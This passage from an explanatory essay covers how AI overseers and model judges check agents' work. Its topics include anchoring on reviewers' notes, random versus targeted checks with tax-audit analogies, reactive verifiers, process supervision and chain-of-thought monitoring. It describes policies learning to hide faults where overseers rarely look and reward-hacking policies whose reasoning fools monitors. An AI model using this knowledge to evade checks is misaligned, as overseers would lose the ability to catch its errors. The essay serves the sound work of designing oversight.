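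The instruction's score also overstates how well it works, because the researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would face. A similar warning tested by Kapetanovic and colleagues prevented the average loss of accuracy when GPT-4.1 saw wrong labels on messages the classifier had got right, but it did not reduce the drop in score on the one summary they tested.

Telling a model to ignore a fact doesn't have the same effect as withholding it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models to make decisions about matters such as loans and promotions, with and without the person's race and gender. Telling the models to ignore these details reduced the average bias between groups, but moved individual decisions further from those the same models made without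 the details. Asking them to imagine not knowing the details moved the decisions further still. The study didn't test judges' notes, but its result favours deleting a note over telling the judge to disregard it.

### Notes that are sometimes right

The expert's note always contradicted the judge, so the totals in the table are a poor guide to the effect of real notes. On a pass-or-fail question, a note that contradicts the judge is right exactly when the judge is wrong. The note was right 40% of the time for the weaker judge and only 20% for the better one, which is why it appeared to harm only the better judge.

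Suppose instead that a reviewer is right 90% of the time, whether or not the judge is, and that a note agreeing with the judge changes nothing. The accuracy of a judge that is right 80% of the time without a note, and has the flip rates from the table, would then rise to 84.0% with the note and 81.8% with the note and the instruction. If the reviewer were right only half the time, it would fall to 75.8% and 79.2%. Without the instruction, the note helps only if the reviewer is right more than about 71% of the time. The instruction can now hurt as well as help, because it makes the judge resist good notes along with bad ones.

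Even in the good case, the judge is right less than 90% of the time after reading the reviewer's verdicts, so a team that knew its reviewer was right 90% of the time would get more accurate results by adopting those verdicts directly. If the reviewer and the judge tend to fail on the same runs, the note will correct fewer errors than these figures suggest.

### Revealing the note after a recorded verdict

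Brown and colleagues argue for "calibration, not censorship". They want a judge that keeps reading earlier verdicts but believes them only when its own investigation confirms them. Their best evidence is that about a third of the helpful flips came from a new and decisive check. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, and the website blocked the judge from reading the list. Without any note, the judge assumed the claim was true. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't on the list.

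The other two-thirds of helpful flips are less impressive. In 38% of all helpful flips, the judge reread evidence it already had, and in 29% it adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right. None of the four protections separated the good corrections from the lucky ones, so this kind of calibration is still a goal for designers.

Changing the order may get closer to it. The judge investigates without the note, records a verdict with its evidence, and only then sees the note. It may change the verdict only by citing a new check that someone else can repeat. The note can't lead the judge to stop investigating early before the first verdict, and if the judge then trusts the note too much and changes its verdict without new evidence, the rule rejects the change. If the rule blocked every harmful change and kept only the well-investigated third of the helpful ones, the judges in the table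 would rise from 60% to about 64% and from 80% to about 82%. These figures are upper limits. Nobody has tested the procedure on judges with tools, but simpler experiments suggest that the details matter.

The judge needs to see its own earlier verdicts. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked a 12-billion-parameter model which of two latitudes was right for a city, then told it that another model had chosen the other one. It changed its answer 85% of the time when the researchers hid its first answer and 39% when they left it visible. But seeing its own answer also made the model more confident when it had learned nothing new, so a visible verdict can keep a judge from accepting a correction as well as from adopting a mistake. Even so, the model gave opposing advice about twice the weight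 that the adviser's stated accuracy justified.

The second look also seems to work better in a fresh prompt, where models abandon fewer correct answers, though they catch somewhat fewer of their own errors. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) showed eight models rival answers to multiple-choice questions they had already answered. When the rival answer and its reasoning came as the user's next message, the models gave up 45% of their correct answers and 66% of their wrong ones. When the same models compared the two answers side by side in a new prompt, they gave up 31% and 56%. A flat assertion of the rival answer, without reasoning, was the most persuasive and led them to give up 76% of their correct answers.

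A cautious version of the procedure would therefore have a program compare the recorded verdict with the note and open a fresh prompt only when they disagree. In the earlier example, the 80% judge and the 90% reviewer would disagree in 26% of runs. The new prompt would contain the recorded verdict, its evidence, and the note's specific claim, reworded as something to check. It would leave out the reviewer's title and conclusion. Human second examiners in some fields work under similar restrictions.

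Not all three kinds of earlier judgment are worth this effort. A reviewer's note may contain a claim that the judge can check, such as a missing row. A triage label usually contains only a verdict, so the designer can keep it out of the prompt and use it to decide which runs get a second assessment. The designer can delete a score from the last round, because it applies to a draft that has since been replaced. The list of faults behind that score is more useful, because once the judge has scored the new draft, it can check whether the policy has fixed them.

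## Choosing where to look in the work

An overseer seldom has time to check every step, file and claim in a run, so she has to choose which parts to check. Looking at the work first can help her more with this choice than with any of her other decisions.

Some clues about where to look appear only once the work exists, such as a command that failed four times before it passed, a figure with no source, or a file that the agent changed in its last minute. The work may also contain faults that nobody would have listed beforehand, such as the two-by-two matrix shortcut that Sun and colleagues describe. Judging by the test writers in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, reading the work does less harm to an overseer's choice of where to look than to the answers she expects. If she takes those answers from the task, she can therefore use the work to choose where to look with little risk of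 copying its errors.

### One fault in a hundred steps

Suppose an agent's run has 100 steps, one of them is faulty, and the overseer has time to check ten. Assume she recognises the fault whenever she checks the faulty step. If she picks ten steps at random, she finds the fault 10% of the time. If she instead skims the run and checks the ten steps that look most suspicious, and the faulty step is among them 60% of the time, she finds it six times as often.

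She could also split her time, checking her top five and five random steps from the other 95. How well this works depends on where in the top ten the fault tends to fall. If all ten places are equally likely, her top five contain the fault 30% of the time. The random five add 70% × 5/95, or about 4 percentage points, for a total of 34%. But if the fault is always in the top five whenever it makes the top ten, the split finds it 62% of the time. That slightly beats pure targeting, because checking places six to ten would never find the fault. She should keep working down her list only while the next step on it is more likely to be faulty than a random one from the rest.

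Targeted checks are better than random ones as long as the top ten contain the fault more than 10% of the time, and even a rough ranking should achieve that. Targeting can also be worthwhile when the ranking takes a lot of time. If the fault is equally likely to be in each of the top ten places, each targeted check has a 6% chance of finding it. She could therefore spend the time of eight checks on skimming, and the remaining two would still have a 12% chance of finding the fault, slightly better than the 10% chance from ten random checks.

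### When the policy learns where she looks

These figures depend on the assumption that the fault's position is unrelated to the overseer's habits. That assumption can fail if developers train the policy on her verdicts. Training discourages whatever she catches, so even without any intent on the policy's part, faults become rarer in the kinds of steps she always checks and survive elsewhere.

| How she uses ten checks | Fault falls as in the example | Fault avoids the steps she targets |
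|---|---|---|
| Ten random | 10% | 10% |
| Ten targeted | 60% | 0% |
| Five targeted, five random | 34% | 5% |

Targeting finds the most faults on average unless more than five-sixths of them fall outside her list, in which case random checking finds the most. The split is never the best of the three in this example, but she can use it without knowing how far the policy has adapted. If the policy has adapted fully and leaves one fault in every run, the split has a 66% chance of catching at least one over 20 runs, compared with 88% for random checks and zero for targeted ones.

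As with the conference schedule, a program should draw the random steps only after the policy has finished. It should also keep the overseer from redrawing them if they look dull.

### Estimating how often the policy errs

An overseer needs different samples to find faults and to measure how common they are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps are faulty and the overseer checks 100. A random sample contains five faults on average, which gives the correct rate of 5%. Any one sample would usually put the rate between 1% and 9%, but the estimates are not systematically too high or too low. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased*.

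If a set of 1,000 items contains 50 faults, a targeted sample of 100 might contain 30 of them. Scaling up from that sample gives an estimate of 300 faults, six times too many. The overseer can't correct this by dividing by six, because she can't know the right divisor without knowing how many faults the sample missed. Comparisons over time can also mislead her. If the same targeting finds 15 faults next month, the policy may have improved, or its faults may have moved to places the targeting misses.

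She can get some of both benefits by drawing steps at random with unequal probabilities. Say she sorts the steps into 100 suspicious ones, each checked with probability 1/2, and 900 others, each checked with probability 1/18. She still makes about 100 checks. To estimate the total number of faults, she weights each fault she finds by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a fault from the suspicious group counts as 2 and a fault from the other group counts as 18. If the suspicious group holds 30 of the 50 faults, she finds about 16 on average, and her estimate averages 30 + 20 = 50. This is the Horvitz–Thompson method, and it works only if every step has a known chance of selection above zero. Its weakness is that a single fault found among the 900 adds 18 to the estimate, which makes the estimate more variable.

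### How tax authorities combine the two

Tax authorities face this problem every year. They want to recover money, which favours auditing suspicious returns, but they also want to know the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses targeted audits to recover money and a random research sample to estimate the tax gap.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested several ways of combining them. They treated the IRS's research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they already knew what an audit of each return would find. Every year, each method selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns, with the audit results arriving a year late, and estimated the average understatement across all the returns. The researchers repeated this on 20 subsets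 of the data.

| Method of choosing returns | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7 | 53% |
| Highest predicted understatement | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8 | 37% |
| Mostly targeted, some random, estimate from a model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5 | 38% |
| Same, estimate from the random part only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4 | 38% |
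| Random, weighted by risk | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0 | 38% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the estimate's percentage error across the 20 subsets. Targeted audits found more than three times as much money as random audits and involved fewer honest taxpayers. However, the model trained mainly on suspicious returns gave poor estimates for the rest. Making about a tenth of the audits random cut its bias by more than half and reduced revenue only slightly. The differences in revenue among the four methods with targeting are small enough to be due to chance.

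The last row resembles the Horvitz–Thompson example. Its estimate is unbiased in theory and nearly so here, but its spread is twice that of an all-random sample. Another setting of the same method reduced the spread to 24.5 but raised about $1 million less revenue. The experiment doesn't test how taxpayers would adapt, because they had filed these returns years earlier. A designer can use the results on estimation, but they don't show that targeting would stay as profitable against a policy trained on its outcomes.

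When money is short, agencies tend to cut random checks. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in all in the 2025 fiscal year and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, according to its *Compliance presence*. Its research sample is far smaller, and shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 for 2021, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An AI model now scores returns to help choose the sample, and GAO describes a split much like the overseer's. The IRS draws 1,500 returns at random from groups that cover the whole population, then picks 2,500 from the remainder that are more likely to produce a large change in tax.

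A smaller sample makes the estimates less certain and slower to update. The IRS projected a tax gap of $696 billion for 2022, but Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the projection still relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and that an update due in autumn 2025 has not appeared.

Britain has gone further in the same direction. In *Revenue and Customs* (2025), an answer to Parliament, the Treasury minister Tomlinson credited risk-based selection by the tax authority, HMRC, with helping to protect £48 billion in a year. Yet according to TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026), HMRC bases its estimate of the corporation tax that small businesses fail to pay on random audits of just 337 of about 5.1 million businesses. The estimate is over £17 billion, with a range from £9 billion to £23 billion. It is imprecise because the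 sample is small and only some of the audited businesses had errors. The sample's share of the population hardly matters, since a random sample of a few thousand would give a fairly precise figure for a country of any size.

Estimates also drift when an agency has to guess between samples. HMRC (2026) now puts the overall gap for 2022–23 at 6.6% of the tax due, up from estimates of 4.8% in 2024 and 5.7% in 2025. Tax Policy Associates' *Cash is our preferred method of payment* (2026) explains that HMRC fills in recent years for corporation tax by assuming that the rate of underpayment has stayed the same, and that new random audits have generally pushed the figures up. An overseer who measured a policy's error rate once and then relied on targeted checks would also be assuming that the rate stayed the same, even though the system changes with every update.

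### What a random sample still misses

HMRC distinguishes errors in the cases it doesn't audit from errors its auditors miss. Random sampling helps only with errors in unaudited cases. The IRS believes that its examiners overlook nearly half of the income tax that individuals underreport. Adjusting for this raised its estimate of the underreported tax for 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The adjustment compares examiners with one another and estimates what the best of them would have found, so it can't account for evasion that none of them can detect. Similarly, an overseer who recognises only half of the faults in the work she checks would estimate a 5% error rate as 2.5%, however carefully she drew the sample.

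Random audits also can't reach a business that the authority doesn't know exists. Similarly, a sample from an agent's log can't include an action that wasn't logged.

Measures of how well targeting works also need care. The IRS wants few of its targeted audits to end with no change in tax, since a low rate suggests it is picking the right people. But GAO's *Tax Enforcement* points out that the count of changes includes taxpayers who never answered the agency's letters. A team that recorded every unresolved question about a policy's work as a fault would likewise make its targeting look more successful than it was.

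Tax data also show that auditors can target some checks without looking at the individual return. Taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when employers or others send the IRS substantial information about it, and about 55% when they send little or none. An overseer can likewise decide before a run to spend more time checking steps that leave no independent record, such as a phone call known only from the agent's account, than steps that a server logs. The policy may learn that rule too, but it can't use the contents of its work to distract the overseer.

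### Rules that let the report decide

Economists have studied when a report should affect the chance of an audit. In Townsend's 1979 model of *costly state verification*, an investor can't see what a borrower has earned without paying for an audit. The borrower reports the earnings, and the contract states in advance which reports lead to an audit. If each report leads either to a certain audit or to none, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed sum without being audited. If the borrower claims to be unable to pay, the investor audits and takes whatever earnings there are. High reports need no audit because borrowers gain nothing by exaggerating their earnings.

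Mookherjee and Png (1989) let the probability of an audit depend on the report, and showed that auditing a suspicious report only some of the time is generally better than always auditing it. Suppose a reporter gains 20 from a false report if nobody checks it and loses 80 if someone does. At a 20% chance of an audit, the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.8 × 20 = 0.2 × 80), so the auditor can deter lies by auditing just over a fifth of the reports that could hide one.

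The reports to worry about from an AI policy are usually the opposite of the borrower's. If a policy earns reward by claiming success, the overseer needs to audit its claims of success but few of its admissions of failure. Her choice is sighted because she reads the report before deciding whether to investigate, though she sets the rule for that decision before she reads it.

Both models assume that the auditor sticks to the rule, which is hard to do. If the rule works, nobody lies, every audit finds nothing, and the auditor has a reason to stop auditing. *Inspection games* model what happens when she can't commit to a rule. Keep the same gains and losses for the reporter, and suppose that an audit costs the auditor 1 and catching a lie is worth 10 to her. Auditing is then worthwhile for her only if more than 10% of reports are false, and lying is worthwhile for the reporter only if she audits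 less than 20% of them. In equilibrium both are indifferent, so she audits 20% of reports and the reporter lies in 10%. If she could commit to a slightly higher audit rate, she would remove the lies almost entirely for about the same cost.

Unpredictability matters in these games because the side hiding a fault can work around any fixed pattern of checks. If it hides one fault among 100 equally important steps and the checker examines ten, choosing those ten uniformly at random gives a 10% chance of finding the fault, and no method can guarantee a higher chance. When some steps could do more damage, the checker should examine those more often but still give every step some chance of being checked.

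Overseers of AI systems can commit to random checks more easily than most auditors can, because a program can randomly select what to check and withhold approval until someone has done the checks. Deterrence is less certain, because it requires the AI's policy, or the training process that shapes it, to respond to the chance of being caught. A random check can find an innocent mistake, but the prospect of being checked won't prevent one.

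### Fixed and adaptive questions

Looking first can also mean using each answer to choose the next question. Computer scientists have an exact result about how much reading this can save when checking *probabilistically checkable proofs*, which are written in a format that lets a verifier detect a false claim with high probability after reading only a few randomly chosen bits. A *non-adaptive* verifier picks all the positions before reading any, while an *adaptive* verifier uses each bit it reads to choose the next position.

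Suppose an adaptive verifier reads three bits. The first position is fixed, the second is one of two, depending on the first bit, and the third is one of four, depending on the first two. The verifier might therefore read any of seven positions. A non-adaptive verifier could read all seven at once, follow the same branching plan, and reach the same verdict. In general, a non-adaptive verifier needs at most 2^*q* − 1 fixed questions to replace *q* adaptive yes-or-no questions. For ten questions the limit is 1,023, so adaptive checking can require far fewer questions, though the difference is smaller when different branches use the same positions.

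The bound doesn't apply directly to ordinary work. Opening a file reveals far more than one bit, and if each answer could take 1,000 values, replacing the three adaptive questions would take up to 1,001,001 fixed ones, which strengthens the case for adaptive checking. But the result assumes that the proof is finished before the questions start, and that the verifier has fixed its branching plan and its method of drawing random positions. Saved files and a completed log meet the first condition, but a policy that answers questions live does not, because it can adjust its later answers to earlier questions.

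### Letting the judge choose its files

In *reactive verification*, each step of the checking depends on what the overseer has just found. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a reactive judge named Gandalf and compared it with three existing verifiers in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*. They used one agent run on each of 24 tasks from a benchmark of junior investment bankers' work, such as building a merger model in a spreadsheet and presenting it in slides. The experts' rubrics for these tasks contained 2,464 criteria. Two bankers separately judged whether the agent's work met each criterion, agreeing 92% of the time, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels.

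The rubric is blind because its authors wrote it for the task, before anyone saw this agent's work. Many criteria also include the expected answer, such as a value within 5% of $102.1 billion. Only the choice of where to look is sighted, as Gandalf decides for each criterion which files to open, what code to run and when it has seen enough. It works on a copy of the agent's files, so it can't alter the work it is grading.

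The other verifiers are more restricted. AutoRubric reads the full record of the agent's run but can't open the files. Archipelago receives the text of the changed documents and a list of what changed. Agent-as-a-Judge can find and read files, but follows a fixed sequence of steps. Dücker and colleagues also ran all four on 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar and sending messages, with 396 criteria. Each cost in the table is for grading a whole set of tasks once with the judge model, Gemini 3 Flash.

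| Verifier | Wrong verdicts, banking | Cost, banking | Wrong verdicts, assistant | Cost, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

Gandalf made the fewest errors on both sets. Its lead over Archipelago in banking is small, and chance could explain it on the researchers' main measure of accuracy, which focuses on finding unmet criteria. The gap on the assistant tasks is much larger, probably because a copy of the documents doesn't show whether the agent sent a message or changed a booking. AutoRubric reads the record, where such actions do appear, and it came fairly close to Gandalf on those tasks at less than a fifth of the cost.

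Much of Gandalf's low cost in banking comes from grading about half of a task's criteria in one session, rather than from reactive checking. Gandalf can reuse what it has already read, whereas AutoRubric sends the whole record again for every criterion. Limiting Gandalf to eight criteria per session raised its cost to $43, and limiting it to four raised the cost to $72, with no loss of accuracy compared with the cheaper setting.

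Handshake AI, the company behind the study, built both the winner, Gandalf, and the banking test. The team derived Gandalf's design from an earlier version of the same rubrics and gave it a page of banking advice that the three rivals didn't receive. The advice doesn't seem to explain the result, since removing it barely changed accuracy. RewardKit, a reactive verifier that another team developed at about the same time, is a better reason for confidence. With four different judge models, it scored within about 0.01 of Gandalf on a scale from 0 to 1 and cost 24% to 44% less.

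None of the experiments isolates the effect of reactive verification. The researchers switched off Gandalf's banking advice and its special data tools, separately and together, but in every version the judge could still choose its own files and commands. The comparison with Agent-as-a-Judge comes closer, but the two systems also differ in their tools, prompts and number of criteria per session. Dücker and colleagues acknowledge that they compared whole systems. Isolating the effect would require testing the same model with the same files and tools under two conditions. In one, the model would write its full inspection plan from the criterion, and in the other it would choose each step as it goes.

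The evidence that inspecting the work helps at all is somewhat better. In *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted each task several times while an evaluator inspected the results with tools, chose the best attempt and suggested improvements. When the evaluator could only read the existing records, the agent's pass rate fell from 37.0% to 34.3% on office-automation tasks and from 49.5% to 46.0% on bank customer-service tasks, and its quality score on professional documents fell from 82.4% to 80.5%. The drops are modest but consistent, and each figure averages three runs, which varied by about 2 points. The evaluator could still misread what it inspected, and in one case it mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing result.

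The agents in the banking study had no reason to hide faults from Gandalf, and nobody trained them against its verdicts. Because the rubric covers every requirement, a policy trained against those verdicts couldn't escape any criterion, but it could learn which files satisfy the judge and leave errors in the ones the judge rarely opens. A designer can guard against this by having a program pick a few files, cells or log entries at random after each run and requiring the judge to check them too. If these checks keep finding faults where the judge would not have looked, the designer needs to change how the judge chooses what to check.

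## Showing the overseer the policy's reasoning

Many of the steps an overseer might check are reasoning steps that a policy writes out before answering. Scoring each of these steps is called *process supervision*, and scoring only the final answer is called *outcome supervision*.

An overseer has to see a step to score it, so process supervision can't be entirely blind. But she can decide some things before she reads a step, such as what it ought to say. The designer can also choose whether she sees the later steps and the final answer while she scores an earlier step.

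### A wrong third step

Suppose the task is to find the largest solution of *x*³ = 5*x*² − 6*x*, and the policy writes five steps:

1. Move everything to one side: *x*³ − 5*x*² + 6*x* = 0.
2. Take out a factor of *x*: *x*(*x*² − 5*x* + 6) = 0.
3. Divide by *x*, which leaves an equation with the same solutions: *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0.
4. Factorise: (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) = 0, so *x* is 2 or 3.
5. The largest solution is 3.

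The third step is wrong because it loses the solution *x* = 0. The final answer is still right, since 0 isn't the largest solution.

A grader who sees only the result can catch a faulty step only when it changes the result. Here the result matches the correct answer, 3, so she accepts it. If the task had been to count the solutions, the same mistake would have led to 2 instead of 3, and she would have rejected it.

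A grader who reads straight through will find the fault if she stops at step 3 to ask whether *x* could be 0. Little prompts her to ask, because dividing both sides is routine and the last two steps are sound algebra that reaches the right result.

Another grader covers the page and writes down what she expects before uncovering each step. After step 2, she writes that either *x* = 0 or *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0. When she uncovers step 3, she sees that it omits *x* = 0. This is a sequential check repeated at every step. Because she follows the policy's solution instead of solving the whole task first, she can use this check even when the policy takes an approach she wouldn't have chosen.

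Her predictions can also mislead her. If she divides by *x* out of habit, her prediction will match the policy's mistake and reassure her. If she expected step 2 to factorise the whole expression, she will find a mismatch even though the step is correct, so a mismatch justifies checking a step but not yet rejecting it. Each prediction builds on what the policy has already written, so an error she misses early will carry over into her later predictions.

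### Step labels against final answers

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared the two kinds of supervision on competition maths. People marked each step in solutions from a model based on GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative step. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

The researchers used the labels to train a *process reward model*, which estimates the probability that each step is right. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so a solution whose five steps get 0.99, 0.98, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95 scores about 0.17. An *outcome reward model* learned only from whether solutions reached the right final answer.

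Each reward model then picked the best of 100 solutions to each question from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and maths exams. The process model's pick had the right final answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model's pick and 61.3% for the most common answer.

The comparison was uneven because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The labellers had mostly seen convincing solutions with wrong answers, while the outcome model was trained on a much larger random set. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process model instead of humans to label them. The models trained on step labels again performed better.

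But the test scored only final answers, so picking the five-step derivation would have earned full credit. The test shows that step labels help a reward model select correct answers, but doesn't measure how often the selected reasoning was sound.

### Seeing ahead while scoring a step

Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer because it could help them resolve their misunderstandings. They withheld reference solutions so that labellers wouldn't favour one way of solving the problem.

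A process reward model of this kind scores each step at the end of that step. It processes text from left to right, so later steps can't affect an earlier step's score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example in which the score stays high through two correct steps and drops sharply at the third, which is wrong.

It is less clear what a score should mean for steps after the first error. Step 4 of the derivation follows correctly from step 3, but its claim that *x* must be 2 or 3 is false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) handles this by scoring the solution up to each step instead of the step alone. Once one step is wrong, the solution up to any later step is wrong too, so the grader's task is to find the first error.

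A judge that receives the whole solution in one prompt can read later steps before judging earlier ones, which sometimes helps. The labelling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes the later reasoning and tells the judge to mark a step wrong if that reasoning corrected a flaw in the step. For example, if the policy had added after step 5 that it forgot *x* = 0, the remark would reveal the error in step 3.

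Showing the overseer the final answer is less clearly helpful. *FAPO* (2025) looks for solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and its prompts include the correct answer when the judge searches for the earliest error. When a solution's answer is wrong, the judge can infer from the mismatch that there is an error to find. In the five-step derivation, the answer of 3 matches the correct one, which would suggest that nothing is wrong.

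### Finding the first error in a hard proof

Proofs are a harder test, because many have no final answer to compare. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. Three leading models of the time had written the solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so steps 4 and 5 of the derivation would fail along with step 3.

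Each verifier's score reflects how well it handled both correct and flawed solutions, with 100 as the maximum. GPT-5 scored 89.5 at telling whether a solution was right throughout, but 69.7 at identifying the first wrong step. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 and 52.5 on the same tasks. An overseer should therefore expect a judge to be less reliable at finding where a proof fails, perhaps so the policy can fix it, than at deciding whether the proof is correct. The process reward model that did best on an older, easier benchmark scored 78.3 there but 37.3 on this one.

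Weak verifiers failed mainly by accepting nearly everything. Judging by its published scores, Llama 3.3 70B recognised about 98% of the flawless solutions but found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed ones.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, looked more closely at how judges accept flawed proofs. Some repeated the proof's bad reasoning and approved it. Others filled a gap with their own argument and didn't report the gap. A judge could repair the five-step derivation this way by noting that 0 can't be the largest solution anyway. That is true, but the policy wrote something false instead.

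A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step evaluation caused the opposite problem. Judges rejected many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 27%. Naik and colleagues suspect that judges working this way miss how the whole proof resolves an apparent local inconsistency. If so, a grader who uncovers a proof one step at a time should mark an unexplained claim as pending and return to it at the end.

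They got better results by using the judge's habit of repairing proofs as a test. One prompt asks the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. They also searched for a varied set of prompts and found 12 that together let a mid-sized open model identify 137 of 140 errors, compared with 108 for the strictest single prompt.

Prompts that are good at finding errors also lead to too many sound proofs being rejected, so Naik and colleagues built a second set of prompts for giving verdicts. With this set, a proof passes if at least 8 of 12 judgments are favorable. This raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs. The gain comes from reading the same reasoning in several ways, with no extra information about the problem.

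### A reference proof, a marking scheme, both or neither

A designer can also give the grader a *reference solution* or a *marking scheme* to compare the proof against. A reference solution is a complete correct proof. A marking scheme lists the results a proof should establish, the points for each, and the deductions for common faults. People or models can prepare both before anyone sees the policy's proof, so they add a blind element to an otherwise sighted check.

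*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) tested all four combinations. Experts scored 435 proofs written by three models on a scale from 0 to 7, and six models then graded the same proofs. The table shows the average difference, in points, between each model's grades and the experts'.

| Grader | Both | Marking scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
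|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

The marking scheme helped every grader far more than the reference did. Adding the reference to the scheme improved only o3's grades, though most of the differences between the first two columns are small enough to be due to chance. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, also reports that adding a reference to the marking scheme made its grader slightly worse.

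Without either aid, graders scored bad proofs too high. For proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3's grades averaged 1.7 points higher without materials than with them. The model could apparently follow the argument but couldn't judge how much progress the argument made towards a proof.

Some of the scheme's advantage comes from the study's design, because the experts had graded with the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its grades moved further from the experts'. An overseer who writes her own scheme can expect a smaller gain.

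In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) handled proofs that take a different route from the reference by collecting many human solutions to each problem and grouping similar ones. The grader reads the policy's proof, picks the closest group, and grades the proof with a rubric that a model wrote from that group's solutions. The grader therefore sees the policy's proof before choosing a reference, but the rubric's content doesn't depend on that proof, which leaves few ways for the policy's errors to distort the grading.

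On one set of proofs, the average error was 2.32 points out of 7 with no materials, 2.27 with the matched reference and 1.49 with the rubric as well. On another set, the figures were 1.76, 1.58 and 1.26. The matched reference reduced the error a little, but most of the improvement again came from turning the reference into a rubric. Human graders can be told how to handle proofs that take a different route from the reference. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded whether the argument was sound, however closely it resembled the reference, and gave full credit for complete proofs by unexpected methods.

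For a pass-or-fail verdict, a reference can make up for a weaker judge. Without a reference, Naik and colleagues' smaller models were up to about 10% less accurate than the frontier models. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the judges had a reference, and cheap models were as accurate as frontier models. The two studies used different judges and prompts, so the reference may not explain the whole difference.

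Some models grade worse with the materials. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct proofs and added errors that should lose a known number of points. They call grading without materials "Blind", although the grader still sees the whole proof. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the best model without materials reached 0.53, compared with 0.76 between two human experts. Materials improved the average model, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed better with the experts without them. With materials, these two models often failed to follow the reference and made up content instead.

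Giving a grader wrong materials is worse than giving it none, as Krumdick and colleagues found for short answers. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave graders a deliberately false solution to school and textbook questions. The graders' average error rose from 0.04–0.12 of the available marks to 0.29–0.60, partly because they gave almost no marks to correct answers that differed from the false solution.

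The safest default is probably to give the grader a marking scheme that someone wrote from a checked reference solution before seeing the policy's proof. The designer can add the reference solution if a trial on proofs with known grades shows that it helps this grader mark more accurately.

### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

When the policy is an agent, its reasoning can reveal what its actions don't, such as why it chose an answer. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, the monitor had to detect whether a cue in the prompt had influenced the policy's answer. In several examples, as the policy ran its input through its layers more times, its final answer got shorter and stopped mentioning the cue, even though the prompt asked for a brief explanation. The reasoning before the answer still openly connected the cue to the answer. These were selected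 examples, but they help explain why monitors without access to the reasoning did so much worse.

Reasoning can also persuade a judge to accept a wrong result. A perfect monitor would never do worse by reading more, because it could ignore anything misleading, but real monitors can't be relied on to ignore what misleads them.

The reasoning also doesn't always contain the evidence an overseer needs. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studied policies trained on flawed rewards that had learned to earn reward in unintended ways. When monitors made errors, they mostly missed this behaviour, because the written reasoning looked consistent with the intended task. They did better when the reasoning was long and included a draft of the output. A much stronger monitor improved detection scores by only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It caught no more cases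 in a task where the policy was biased by a model's identity, because the reasoning rarely mentioned identity.

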